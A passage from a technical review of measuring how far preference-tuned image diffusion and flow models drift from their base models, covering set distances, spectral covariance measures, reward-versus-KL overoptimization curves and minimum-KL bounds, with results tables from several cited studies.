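which grows as tuning changes the individual images. A floor from two batches with different seeds is too high for a lightly tuned model in this design. Sharing seeds reduces noise when comparing several tuned models, but anyone who wants to subtract a measured floor should give the tuned model seeds that the base batch didn't use.

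Chong and Forsyth correct the bias by computing the distance at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite sample. Chen and colleagues improve on this and add a method that estimates the bias terms directly. They tested their estimators on 10,000 to 50,000 images. The simplest extrapolation doubles the estimate from two thirds of the images and subtracts the estimate from the remaining third. In the example above, with 192 images in each set, this gives about 3,000 instead of the correct value, zero, because the bias at such small sizes isn't yet inversely proportional to the number of images. The unbiased MMD estimator is a better choice for batches of 64.

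### Adding a set distance to the reward

Passaro and colleagues developed their method because they object to the usual penalty on changes in velocity. That penalty can apply even when the distribution of a model's finished images hasn't changed, because trajectory KL differs from output KL.

Their method, Distributional Functional Rewards (DFR), adds a term for the set of images to the proxy reward. A set distance belongs to a whole batch, but training needs a score for each image. They get one by calculating how the set distance would change if the model made that image slightly more often. An image that would increase the distance gets a lower score. Training then treats this score as an ordinary black-box reward, without backpropagating through the encoder. They tried three versions:

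- **DFR-MMD** scores an image by its average distance from the tuned model's other images for the prompt, minus its average distance from eight base images. It works directly on the generator's latents, with $b=1.75$, and needs no encoder.
- **DFR-FD** lowers the score of images that move the mean or the spread of the features away from the base model's. It uses three encoders. Training makes only 24 images per prompt, too few to estimate a covariance for each one, so this version pools the variation within prompts across all of them.
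- **DFR-DS** scores an image by its average DreamSim distance from the tuned model's other images for the same prompt. It rewards variety but has no term that favours the base model's images.

Passaro and colleagues also keep the velocity penalty, since it stabilises training and helps limit drift. The penalty and the additional reward are compatible in theory, because the gap between trajectory KL and output KL still closes at the optimum. The reward increases the time per training step by at most 9%.

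### Equal reward at different distances

To test DFR, Passaro and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval and, separately, on text rendering. They compared DFR with RAM, the method it builds on, at several values of the KL coefficient $\beta$, which sets the strength of RAM's velocity penalty. They trained every RAM and DFR configuration with three random seeds and evaluated the first checkpoint to reach a chosen reward. They also included single checkpoints from other methods, such as Flow-GRPO and two methods related to RAM (AWM and DiffusionNFT). The table gives average distances on the GenEval prompts at a GenEval score of 0.95.

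| Method | FID from base | DINOv2 distance from base |
|---|---|---|
| DFR-FD, $\beta=2$ | 111 | 980 |
| DFR-MMD, $\beta=2$ | 111 | 990 |
| RAM, $\beta=3$ | 113 | 1,030 |
| Flow-GRPO | 114 | 1,019 |
| DFR-DS, $\beta=2$ | 115 | 1,034 (not held out) |
| RAM, $\beta=2$ | 117 | 1,078 |
| RAM, $\beta=1$ | 133 | 1,211 |
| Reward Score Matching (score 0.94) | 133 | 1,271 |
| DiffusionNFT | 144 | 1,352 |
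| DiffusionNFT, several rewards (score 0.94) | 145 | 1,468 |
| AWM | 159 | 1,412 |

AWM and DFR-FD have almost the same reward, but AWM's FID from the base model is 43% higher. The true difference may be proportionally larger, because sampling noise may inflate both distances and Passaro and colleagues do not report by how much. If 60 points of each figure were sampling noise, AWM's distance would be nearly double DFR-FD's.

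Models with the same GenEval score can still differ a lot in style, lighting, background and variety. The distance can vary even between runs of the same method. For RAM at $\beta=1$, the FID had a standard deviation of 16 points across three training runs that reached the same reward.

The text-rendering results show that one setting can strongly affect distance. All the configurations below raised the text reward from 0.59 to 0.96 on all three seeds.

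| Method | FID from base | Standard deviation across runs | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAM, $\beta=2$ | 219 | 24 | 1.00 |
| RAM, $\beta=4$ | 138 | 7 | 1.85 |
| RAM, $\beta=5$ | 137 | 5 | 2.05 |
| DFR-DS, $\beta=5$ | 136 | 5 | 2.08 |
| DFR-MMD, $\beta=4$ | 125 | 1 | 2.50 |
| DFR-FD, $\beta=4$ | 121 | 5 | 2.70 |

Raising $\beta$ from 2 to 5 doubled RAM's training time but lowered its distance from 219 to 137 at the same proxy reward, with nearly all of the drop between $\beta=2$ and $\beta=4$. ImageReward, which was not used in training, was 1.00 for the base model, 0.55 at $\beta=2$ and 1.04 at $\beta=5$.

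A distance therefore means little without the reward at which it was measured. If one run has an FID of 219 and another reaches the same lettering accuracy at 137, the larger distance was not necessary for that accuracy. Comparing methods at equal reward also prevents an undertrained model from looking good just because it has barely moved from the base model. A single reward level still gives only one point per method, whereas Liu, Xiao and colleagues plot curves of reward against per-prompt FID.

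Raising $\beta$ can't lower the distance indefinitely, because it also limits the reward. At $\beta=4$ on GenEval, the reward peaked between steps 170 and 240 in every run and then declined, and not all three runs reached 0.95. On text rendering, the reward peaked at 0.95 with $\beta=8$ and at 0.92 with $\beta=12$. This limit is the main argument for adding a set distance to the reward. At a GenEval score of 0.96, which RAM reached on all three seeds only at $\beta=2$, DFR-MMD had an FID of 111 against RAM's 120. DFR-MMD's advantage is less clear at 0.95, where its FID differs from that of RAM at $\beta=3$ by less than the variation between runs, though it is still ahead in DINOv2 features.

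Some rows in the GenEval table should be read with more caution. Passaro and colleagues sampled most models at a guidance weight of 4.5, but they sampled the version of DiffusionNFT trained on several rewards at 1.0, as its developers prescribe, so its distance may partly reflect the difference in guidance. The encoder also affects which model is farthest from the base model. It is AWM in Inception features and this version of DiffusionNFT in DINOv2 features.

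Distances on different prompt sets are harder to compare. Passaro and colleagues also measured the GenEval models on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts, and found FIDs from 117 to 184. The two prompt sets may have different floors, so these FIDs don't show that the models changed more on DrawBench. The ranking of the methods within DrawBench is more informative, and AWM is again farthest in Inception features.

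### Held-out encoders

When training directly reduces a distance between sets of images, a small value of that distance is no longer independent evidence that the images stayed close to the base model's. The images may match the base model's in one encoder's features and still look different. As with a proxy reward, the remedy is to evaluate the images with a measure that wasn't used in training.

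Passaro and colleagues apply this rule to encoders, so a distance doesn't count for or against a method that trained on the same encoder or a closely related one. DFR-DS trains on the part of DreamSim built from DINO, so they exclude the distances from that part and from DINOv2, a later model in the DINO family. DFR-FD trains on features from ConvNeXt-V2, SigLIP2 and CLIP, so the Inception and DINOv2 distances remain valid for it. DFR-MMD uses only the generator's latents, so they count every encoder as held out.

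Deciding which encoders are closely related takes judgement. Passaro and colleagues count the part of DreamSim built from OpenCLIP as held out for DFR-FD, even though DFR-FD trains on a CLIP encoder. They point out that the OpenCLIP network is smaller, learned from different data and was further trained on human judgements of similarity. A stricter reader might exclude it. The drift results don't depend on this choice, since they use Inception and DINOv2.

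Anyone reporting a set distance should list every encoder used in training, including those in the proxy reward, and measure the distance with at least one unrelated encoder. Even then, a Fréchet distance combines a shift in the images and a loss of variety into one number, while some measures of variety don't detect a change of style.

A small set distance from the base model can also mean that tuning preserved the base model's faults. Passaro and colleagues acknowledge that their method preserves the base model's biases along with its variety. If a base model draws nearly every engineer as a man, tuning it to draw more women as engineers would increase the set distance, so a penalty on that distance would discourage the correction. The penalty's strength should therefore depend on how much of the base model's behaviour is worth keeping.

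## Separating a shift in the images from a loss of variety

Tuning can change a model's images for a prompt in two ways. In a shift, the images become different on average. The pictures for "a cat" might turn from photographs into watercolours but still show cats in many poses and settings. In narrowing, the images become more alike, until every seed gives nearly the same cat. The Fréchet distance rises in both cases, so the distance alone doesn't show which one happened.

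The difference matters because tuning is often meant to shift the images but rarely meant to make them less varied. Some loss of variety is useful. For example, when a prompt asks for four giraffes, a tuned model should stop drawing three or five. But people who generate several images for one prompt usually want a choice, and they lose it when the pose and background stop varying.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, give an example of a wanted shift. They tuned FLUX.1-dev to produce more realistic images. For this they used the difference between an image's HPSv2 scores for two versions of the prompt, one with a wanted word such as "realistic" and one with an unwanted word. Trained annotators rated 38.9% of the tuned model's images excellent for realism, up from 8.2% for the base model, while the ordinary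 HPSv2 score stayed at 0.289. A policy-gradient method trained on the ordinary score raised it to 0.297, but the share of images rated excellent fell to 5.3%.

### Reference mismatch

*Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference* (Hong, Paul and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "reference mismatch" for a large difference between the images people prefer and those the base model (the reference) makes. The researchers created such a mismatch with pairs of SDXL images in which the preferred image was pixel art or a cartoon and the rejected one was realistic. They wanted to make the preferred style the tuned model's default.

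Diffusion-DPO, which scores images by how much more likely they are under the trained model than under the base model, failed to produce the new styles. Hong and colleagues' own method, which trains without reference to a base model, did produce them and won at least 73% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. But ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which also has no tie to the base model, failed too, so these results don't prove that the tie was the obstacle. SDXL had generated all the preferred images itself, so it could already make pixel art but rarely did when the prompt didn't ask for it.

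Jena and colleagues use the term in two related senses. In training, it means that a penalty for leaving the base model stops the tuned model from learning what people prefer. In measurement, it means that the tuned model's image features have shifted or rotated relative to the base model's. A shift changes the average of the features, while a rotation changes which features vary, so images that differed mostly in pose before tuning might differ mostly in colour afterward. Jena and colleagues want a measure of variety to be unaffected by either change.

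In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) take a stricter view of shifts. They argue that preference tuning should only change how often the model makes images that the base model can already make, because the ideal KL-regularised model is a reweighted base model. They concede that going further can help when the base model is weak. Taken literally, their rule forbids almost nothing, because a smooth flow from Gaussian noise gives every region of latent space some probability. In practice, a shift has to be judged by how rare the new images were before tuning.

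### How narrowing arises

A model's output can narrow even when the reward has no flaw. Jena and colleagues prove that if training maximises the average reward without a penalty, the ideal model makes only the highest-scoring image for each prompt, or a mix of images tied for the highest score, because an average can't exceed the maximum. They call this collapse reward hacking and consider it inevitable under that objective. But if the top-scoring image really is the best one, the model hasn't exploited any flaw, so "narrowing" is the more accurate word. Rewards such as PickScore score each image separately, as Passaro and colleagues point out, so a model loses no reward by making the same picture for every seed.

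A KL penalty prevents complete collapse, but a small difference in reward can still concentrate the images in one kind. Suppose the base model makes 64 kinds of image equally often, and one kind scores 0.5 higher than the rest. At $\beta=0.1$, the ideal tuned model makes that kind 70% of the time.

*RefMix* (Kim, Simon and colleagues, 2026) explains how training a model on its own images can further reduce the variety of what it produces. A kind of image with probability $p$ appears in a batch of $N$ images with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. With 24 images per prompt, a kind that makes up 2% of the model's output appears in 38% of batches, and one that makes up 0.5% appears in only 11%. A batch that lacks a kind of image doesn't directly train the model to keep making it, so that kind tends to become rarer.

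Kim and colleagues counter this by using the base model for roughly the first tenth of the denoising steps in three quarters of the training images. Adding this to RAM on GenEval raised the variety of the images by 71%, while the reward rose from 0.822 to 0.837. Some of the gain came from also using the base model for the early steps when generating the test images. But when DiffusionNFT did the same at test time, their method still produced up to 44% more variety at equal reward, which means that much of the usual narrowing is unnecessary for the reward.

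### What each change costs in KL

Suppose again that the base model makes 64 equally likely kinds of image, and that tuning leaves only one, with all the variation within that kind intact. The output KL is $\ln 64\approx4.2$ nats. Now suppose that the latent has 65,536 independent Gaussian values and that tuning moves each one by 0.05 standard deviations. The output KL is

$$65{,}536\times\frac{0.05^2}{2}\approx 82\text{ nats}.$$

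Each value has barely moved, and the images are as varied as before, but the KL is about 20 times that of the collapse. A KL limit of 10 nats would rule out this small shift but allow the loss of 63 of the 64 kinds.

A shift doesn't always produce a larger distance than narrowing, however. Halving the standard deviation of every latent value, without moving the average, produces a distance of about 21,000 nats. Correlations between latent values also affect the distance. If each value has an independent part with standard deviation 1, plus a part common to the whole image with standard deviation 0.5, raising every value by 0.05 produces a distance of only 0.005 nats, because the base model already makes many images with higher or lower values throughout.

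### The spectral distances

Jena and colleagues propose a distance that compares only the spread of the image features. It starts from the covariance matrix of each model's features. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ of this matrix are the variances along its principal directions, from the most variable direction to the least. The spectral covariance distance (SCD) matches the two models' eigenvalues by rank and adds up the squared differences:

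$$\mathrm{SCD}=\sum_i\big(\lambda_i^{\text{tuned}}-\lambda_i^{\text{base}}\big)^2 .$$

The logarithmic version (LSCD) compares ratios instead:

$$\mathrm{LSCD}=\sum_i\left(\log\frac{\lambda_i^{\text{tuned}}}{\lambda_i^{\text{base}}}\right)^2 .$$

Neither formula contains the mean, so shifting all the features by the same amount has no effect. Because the eigenvalues are matched by rank, the result doesn't depend on the directions in which the features vary. With a single feature, the only eigenvalue is the variance. The table compares three tuned models with a base model whose feature follows $N(0,1)$, where the second number is the variance.

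| Tuned model | Fréchet distance | SCD | LSCD | Output KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed, $N(0,\,0.25)$ | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1.92 | 0.32 |
| Shifted, $N(1,\,1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Widened, $N(0,\,4)$ | 1 | 9 | 1.92 | 0.81 |

The Fréchet distance from the base model is four times as large for the shifted model as for the narrowed one, but the spectral distances rank these two models in the opposite order. A large spectral distance can also come from a gain in variety, as in the widened model. The LSCD is the same whether the variance falls to a quarter or quadruples.

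*Imaginative Generative AI* (2026) uses a related quantity, the entropy of the covariance spectrum, which shows whether variety has risen or fallen. The entropy is $\ln 64$ if a model makes 64 kinds of image equally often and their features are at right angles to one another, and zero if every image is the same. It describes one model at a time, so it has to be computed for the base model too.

The two spectral distances also weight directions differently. A drop in an eigenvalue from 10 to 9 adds 1 to the SCD and 0.01 to the LSCD. A drop from 0.1 to 0 adds only 0.01 to the SCD but makes the LSCD infinite. With only 50 images, at least 1,999 of the 2,048 Inception eigenvalues are zero, so anyone computing the LSCD must leave out the smallest eigenvalues or set a minimum value, and the result depends on that choice.

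### Reward against variety in the 2024 experiments

Jena and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL on PickScore and HPSv2, for four combinations of model and reward. They used DRaFT and backpropagated the reward's gradient through only the last denoising step. To measure variety, they generated 50 images for each of 40 complex prompts, with the same seeds for every model. They compared these images with the base model's using FID, recall and both spectral distances.

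Recall is the share of the base model's images that fall within the range of the tuned model's images. A base image is within range if its features lie inside at least one of a set of spheres. Each sphere is centred on the features of one tuned image and is just large enough to reach that image's tenth-nearest tuned neighbour.

The plain tuned models gained reward but lost much of the base model's variety. Jena and colleagues compared three ways to keep more of it. One was a KL penalty at a range of strengths. Another was LoRA scaling, which shrinks the weight changes that tuning made. The third was annealed importance guidance (AIG), their method of letting the base model dominate the early steps and the tuned model the late ones. It weights the two models' predictions as follows:

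$$\gamma(t)\,f_{\text{base}}(x_t,t)+\big(1-\gamma(t)\big)f_{\text{tuned}}(x_t,t),\qquad \gamma(t)=1-\left(\frac{T-t}{T}\right)^p .$$

With $p=2$, the base model still has 75% of the weight halfway through. Changing $p$ adjusts the balance without retraining, although most steps require running both networks.

For the models tuned on PickScore, AIG gave the best trade-off between reward and variety on every measure. LoRA scaling came close on FID, but its recall was low and its spectral distance was higher, especially for SDXL. Most of that difference would not have shown up in FID alone. For the models tuned on HPSv2, AIG's advantage was smaller, and the KL penalty did better than LoRA scaling.

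In the user study, the 36 participants compared nine AIG images with nine from the plain tuned model for the same prompt. They judged which set was more varied, which looked better and which matched the prompt better, with ties allowed. AIG's advantage in variety and quality held for all four combinations and when each participant's votes had equal weight. The study didn't compare AIG with LoRA scaling or the KL penalty, or test whether the spectral distance predicts the votes.

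### Later use of the measure

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since most recent work tunes flow-matching models. The spectral distances seem to have had little use since. One exception is *ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues, 2025), which tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL with ReFL. It computed FID and both spectral distances against 10,000 real photographs instead of the base model's images, and measured variety as the average DINO distance between images from the same prompt. The table gives its figures for SDXL tuned on PickScore.

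| How they sampled from the tuned model | Average DINO distance | FID | SCD | LSCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model throughout | 0.122 | 47.0 | 0.0179 | 0.135 |
| AIG | 0.206 | 46.5 | 0.0202 | 0.075 |
| Base model for the first half of the steps | 0.217 | 34.8 | 0.0111 | 0.054 |

AIG raised the DINO distance by 68% but hardly changed the FID. The SCD became slightly worse, while the LSCD fell by almost half. AIG worsened the SCD in three of the four combinations of generator and reward, although one of those differences was no larger than the stated error. It improved both the LSCD and the DINO distance in all four.

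Part of the disagreement may come from the comparison with photographs, which makes the distances depend on how the base model already differed from photographs. The distances also cover many prompts at once, so they depend on the variety of subjects. The SCD depends mostly on the few largest eigenvalues. Participants in Jena and colleagues' study found AIG's images more varied than the plain tuned model's, which favours the DINO distance and the LSCD over the SCD. But they judged images from models tuned with DRaFT, so this is only indirect support.

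### Changes that a spectral distance misses

Some reward hacking shifts all the images in the same way. Shen and colleagues, who tuned FLUX for realism, report that HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish tones, PickScore to purple images and ImageReward to overexposed ones. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that training on HPSv2 made images oversaturated, while training on another reward, UnifiedReward, made them unnaturally dark even as the score kept rising. If tuning gives every image the same red tint, the average features move but their spread may hardly change. The spectral distance can then stay near zero as the hacking gets worse. Extreme saturation might raise the distance somewhat, since colours at their maximum can no longer vary.

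Jena and colleagues saw an unwanted shift in their own models. Tuning made the images look cartoonish and dreamlike, even for prompts that asked for a photo, so the images matched their prompts less well. AIG kept more of the new style than LoRA scaling did, and its images matched the photo prompts slightly less well. Under a measure designed to ignore shifts, this fault doesn't lower AIG's score for variety.

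Narrowing may also make such hacks more likely. Wang and colleagues point out that group-based methods like Flow-GRPO divide each image's reward by the standard deviation within its group. Similar images tend to get nearly equal scores, so the division turns tiny differences, including those caused by the reward's biases, into strong training signals. A model that has already narrowed will produce more groups with nearly equal scores.

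Matching eigenvalues by rank also hides which variety has been lost. Suppose the base model's images have a variance of 4 in pose and 1 in colour, and tuning swaps the two. The images have lost most of their variety in pose, but the sorted eigenvalues are still 4 and 1, so both spectral distances are zero. The same happens if tuning changes a model's output from 90% photographs and 10% drawings to 10% photographs and 90% drawings.

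### Companion measures

The simplest addition is to report the two terms of the Fréchet distance separately. The mean term measures the shift. In the one-dimensional example, it is 1 for the shifted model and 0 for the narrowed one. The covariance term rises when the features narrow, but it also rises when they vary in new directions.

Recall falls when the tuned model no longer covers some of the base model's images, but it can also fall when all the tuned model's images shift. Precision, the share of tuned images that fall within the range of the base model's, helps to tell these cases apart. A loss of variety alone lowers recall but leaves precision high, while a large shift lowers both. With 50 images and spheres that reach the tenth neighbour, each sphere holds about a fifth of the set, so recall computed for one prompt can miss the loss of an uncommon kind of image.

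The average DreamSim distance between the images a model generates for the same prompt measures variety more directly. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) uses it alongside LPIPS to detect what it calls diversity collapse. Lee, Kim and colleagues use LPIPS the same way in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025). When they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score, the average distance between images fell from 0.65 to 0.48 with DDPO and 0.46 with DRaFT.

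Passaro and colleagues give an identity that connects the DreamSim average to the covariance matrix. If $z$ is an image's DreamSim feature vector scaled to length one, and $z'$ is the vector of another image for the same prompt, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-z^\top z'\big]=1-\big\|\mathbb{E}[z]\big\|^2=\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(z).$$

The average distance is therefore the total variance of the scaled features, which is the sum of the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. Unlike a spectral distance, it rises and falls with variety. In the text-rendering experiments, two models with FIDs of 136 and 137 had average DreamSim distances of 0.224 and 0.192. The first had trained with a reward for variety, and the FID barely reflects its advantage.

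A total variance still doesn't show which kinds of image have disappeared. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) describes a training method that groups images by visual similarity and gives a larger bonus to those in small groups. An evaluator could use the same grouping as a measurement by pooling the base and tuned images for one prompt, sorting them into groups by DreamSim distance, and counting how many images in each group came from each model. A group with 20 base images and no tuned ones represents a kind of image that the tuned model no longer makes or rarely makes, and looking through those 20 images will show what it is.

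## Plotting reward against distance

A curve of reward against distance shows more than a comparison at a single reward level does. The horizontal axis shows distance from the base model, and the vertical axis shows how much the proxy reward and a held-out measure have changed from the base model's scores. Each point is either a checkpoint from one training run or the final model from one of several runs with different penalty strengths.

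The proxy reward and the held-out measure typically both rise at first. If the held-out measure then levels off and falls while the proxy reward keeps climbing, the distance at which the held-out measure peaks marks the start of overoptimization. A plot of proxy reward alone doesn't show this point. It only shows how far different methods move from the base model to reach the same reward.

### The curve for language models

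The best-known curve of this kind comes from work on language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because collecting enough human judgements to track true reward throughout training would have been too expensive. They called this model's score the gold reward. They used the model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

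For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{tuned}\,\|\,\text{base})}.$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curve, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. The square root is there because KL behaves like a squared distance.

The slope of the curve is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$. Setting it to zero puts the peak at

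$$d_{\text{peak}}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}-1\right),$$

where the gain is $\beta\,d_{\text{peak}}$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.3$, the peak is at $d\approx10.3$, or a KL of about 106 nats, and the gain there is 3.1. The gain is back to zero at about 786 nats.

The peak's location is very sensitive to the constants. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.25 moves it from 106 nats to 403. But the peak is also broad, whatever the constants. The formula gives 95% of the maximum gain at half the peak's KL and 92% at twice that KL, so stopping somewhat early loses little of the gain.

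Gao and colleagues also studied best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. For this method, the gold reward followed $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, which peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. They chose this form using data up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment that went up to 10 nats. They are less confident about the reinforcement-learning form at short distances, because its slope becomes infinite as $d$ approaches zero.

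Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain a fall in gold reward. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus such noise, the expected gold gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain, which is one half when the two variances are equal. Optimizing the proxy therefore raises the expected gold reward more slowly than the proxy reward, but doesn't lower it. Gao and colleagues conclude that a different kind of noise or some other flaw in the proxy must have caused the fall they observed.

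They also caution against using KL to compare methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same amount of optimization. Changes unrelated to the reward can add KL without affecting either score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a lot while adding very little KL. The KL at which one training method peaks therefore doesn't predict where another will peak.

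### What the follow-ups changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) tested methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The researchers trained language models of three sizes with three such methods, including DPO, at seven penalty strengths each. In place of gold reward, they measured the share of the models' summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones, which also rose and then fell as KL increased. Many runs with weak penalties peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

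Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$, the best-of-$n$ form, fitted about as well as their formula. The hump is therefore better established than the exact formula. The choice of formula matters when someone extrapolates from a few early checkpoints to a peak the run hasn't reached.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. In their theoretical model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gain is at most about

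$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(pM)\}}.$$

$K$ is the KL from the base model, $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, moving farther from the base model can't raise the limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information about which answers are best. Ten times as much preference data raises this threshold by only about 2.3 nats.

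The experiments on data dependence used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the highest gold reward only slightly better than $\log M$ did, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 versus 0.990. The evidence for the square root was stronger with the larger proxies. The experiments used best-of-$n$ and reweighted samples rather than a trained model, so they don't include the extra KL that training adds.

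### The least distance a reward gain needs

Some distance is unavoidable if the reward is to rise at all. Consider a reward that an image either passes or fails, and suppose that training raises the pass rate for a prompt from $p$ to $q$. Sorting images into passes and failures discards information, and discarding information can't increase a KL divergence. The output KL is therefore at least the divergence between the two pass rates:

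$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

Flow-GRPO raised its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95, which needs at least 0.29 nats if every prompt starts at 0.63. A similar gain in percentage points, from 0.01 to 0.38, needs at least 1.09 nats because the base model so rarely makes a passing image.

Unequal starting points raise the minimum. The table applies the formula to the GenEval scores that Liu and colleagues report for each type of prompt, and treats all prompts of the same type alike.

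| Type of prompt | Base model | Tuned model | Least output KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 | 1.36 |
| Colours of two objects | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

The average is 0.40 nats, and more than half of the total comes from position. Differences between prompts of the same type would raise the figure further.

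To see what any additional distance consists of, split the output KL into three parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\underbrace{q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}}_{\text{change in pass rate}}+\;q\,D_{\text{pass}}+(1-q)\,D_{\text{fail}} .$$

$D_{\text{pass}}$ is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions of passing images, and $D_{\text{fail}}$ is the same for failing images. Both are zero if tuning makes every passing image more likely by one factor and every failing image less likely by another. A model tuned this way earns the same reward at the minimum distance, so any extra distance was not needed for the reward. It comes from changes that don't affect a pass-or-fail reward, such as a new style, plainer backgrounds or less variety.

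The excess can also come from reward hacking. Suppose 1% of the base model's passing images pass only because they fool the object detector. A model tuned to a higher pass rate at the minimum distance would keep that share at 1%. If tuning instead reaches a pass rate of 0.95 entirely with images that fool the detector, $D_{\text{pass}}$ is at least $\ln 100\approx4.6$, which adds at least about 4.4 nats to the output KL. If half of the base model's passing images already fool the detector, the added KL can be as low as 0.66 nats. A model can exploit a flaw in the detector without moving far if the base model already makes such images often. This is most likely on difficult prompts, where the base model has few genuine successes.

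Excess distance from the base model isn't necessarily harmful, since people may like a change that the reward ignores. If the distance is a trajectory KL, part of the excess may also be the difference between the KL over sampling paths and the KL over final images.

For rewards with more than two values, the reweighted base model $p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}/Z$ gives the least distance for each level of average reward. Aouad and colleagues' proof of the distance part of their bound gives a simple estimate. For any function $f$ of the image,

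$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{tuned}}[f]\le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{tuned}\,\|\,\text{base})+\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{f}\big].$$

Take $f=t\,(r-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the base model's average reward and $t$ is any positive number. If the base model's rewards for the prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the last term is $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

$$\text{gain}\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

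The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Aouad and colleagues state this for true reward, but the argument also applies to a proxy with roughly normal scores. A gain of two standard deviations then requires $K$ to be at least 2 nats, and a gain of three requires at least 4.5.

### Best-of-16 as a yardstick

Best-of-$n$ sampling also works with images, and its distance from the base model is easy to calculate. Rank every image the base model could make for a prompt by its score, and let $u$ be the fraction of them that score below the chosen image. For a random image, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $n\,u^{n-1}$. If no two images have the same score, the KL is the average of $\ln(n\,u^{n-1})$ over chosen images. Since $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$, this is

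$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n=16$, the result is 1.84 nats. Ties can only lower it, because breaking them at random amounts to adding a hidden random number to each score, and ignoring that number afterwards can't increase the KL.

With a pass-or-fail reward, the difference is large. If a prompt's pass rate is 0.63, the best of 16 images almost always passes, but the KL is only $\ln(1/0.63)\approx0.46$ nats. The best of three passes 95% of the time, at a distance of 0.29 nats, the minimum for that rate. The position prompts start at 0.24 and need 16 images to reach the tuned model's 0.99. The tuned model needs only one image, but the comparison shows how little the distribution of images has to change to reach the same pass rate.

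If scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 images scores 1.77 standard deviations above the base model's mean on average, close to the maximum of 1.92 possible at a KL of 1.84 nats. Best-of-16 also limits exploitation, because no image becomes more than 16 times as likely as under the base model. If an exploit appears in one base image in a million, it appears in at most one chosen image in 62,500. If a tuned model gains about as much reward as best-of-16 but its output KL (not just its trajectory KL) is 20 nats, it didn't need most of that distance to gain the reward.

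### Curves for image generators

No one appears to have published a fitted curve of true reward against KL for image generators. The image studies use other axes, and most plot only the proxy reward. Borrowing the constants from language models would not work, because they differ between proxies and training methods even within language models, and because the KL that image researchers can measure is usually the trajectory KL, which also depends on the sampler.

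Jena and colleagues come closest to a full sweep of penalty strengths. They trained each of their four combinations of generator and reward with KL coefficients of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. Each run took 32 GPU-hours on H100s, so a curve with eight points takes 256 GPU-hours for one generator and one reward. A coefficient of 10 suited SDXL but broke Stable Diffusion 1.4, and smaller coefficients didn't improve SDXL's images.

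The breakdown shows why quality should be plotted against the measured distance rather than the penalty coefficient. In theory, a stronger penalty keeps the tuned model closer to the base model, whose images are fine. Since a strong penalty ruined the images, something probably went wrong in training, and overoptimization of the reward is an unlikely explanation. A plot of quality against the coefficient would show much the same decline whether the cause was a training failure or overoptimization.

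Two papers by Liu, Xiao and colleagues plot reward against the average per-prompt Fréchet distance (FID) from the base model, with one point every five training updates. The 2024 paper introduces a gradient-informed GFlowNet, which is designed to sample images in proportion to the base model's probability times a power of the reward. The 2025 paper introduces VGG-Flow, which trains the change in a flow model's velocity to follow the gradient of the expected future reward. The table shows results for models tuned on the aesthetic score.

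| Generator | Method | Aesthetic score | FID from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Base model | 5.83 | 216 |
| | DDPO | 6.68 | 312 |
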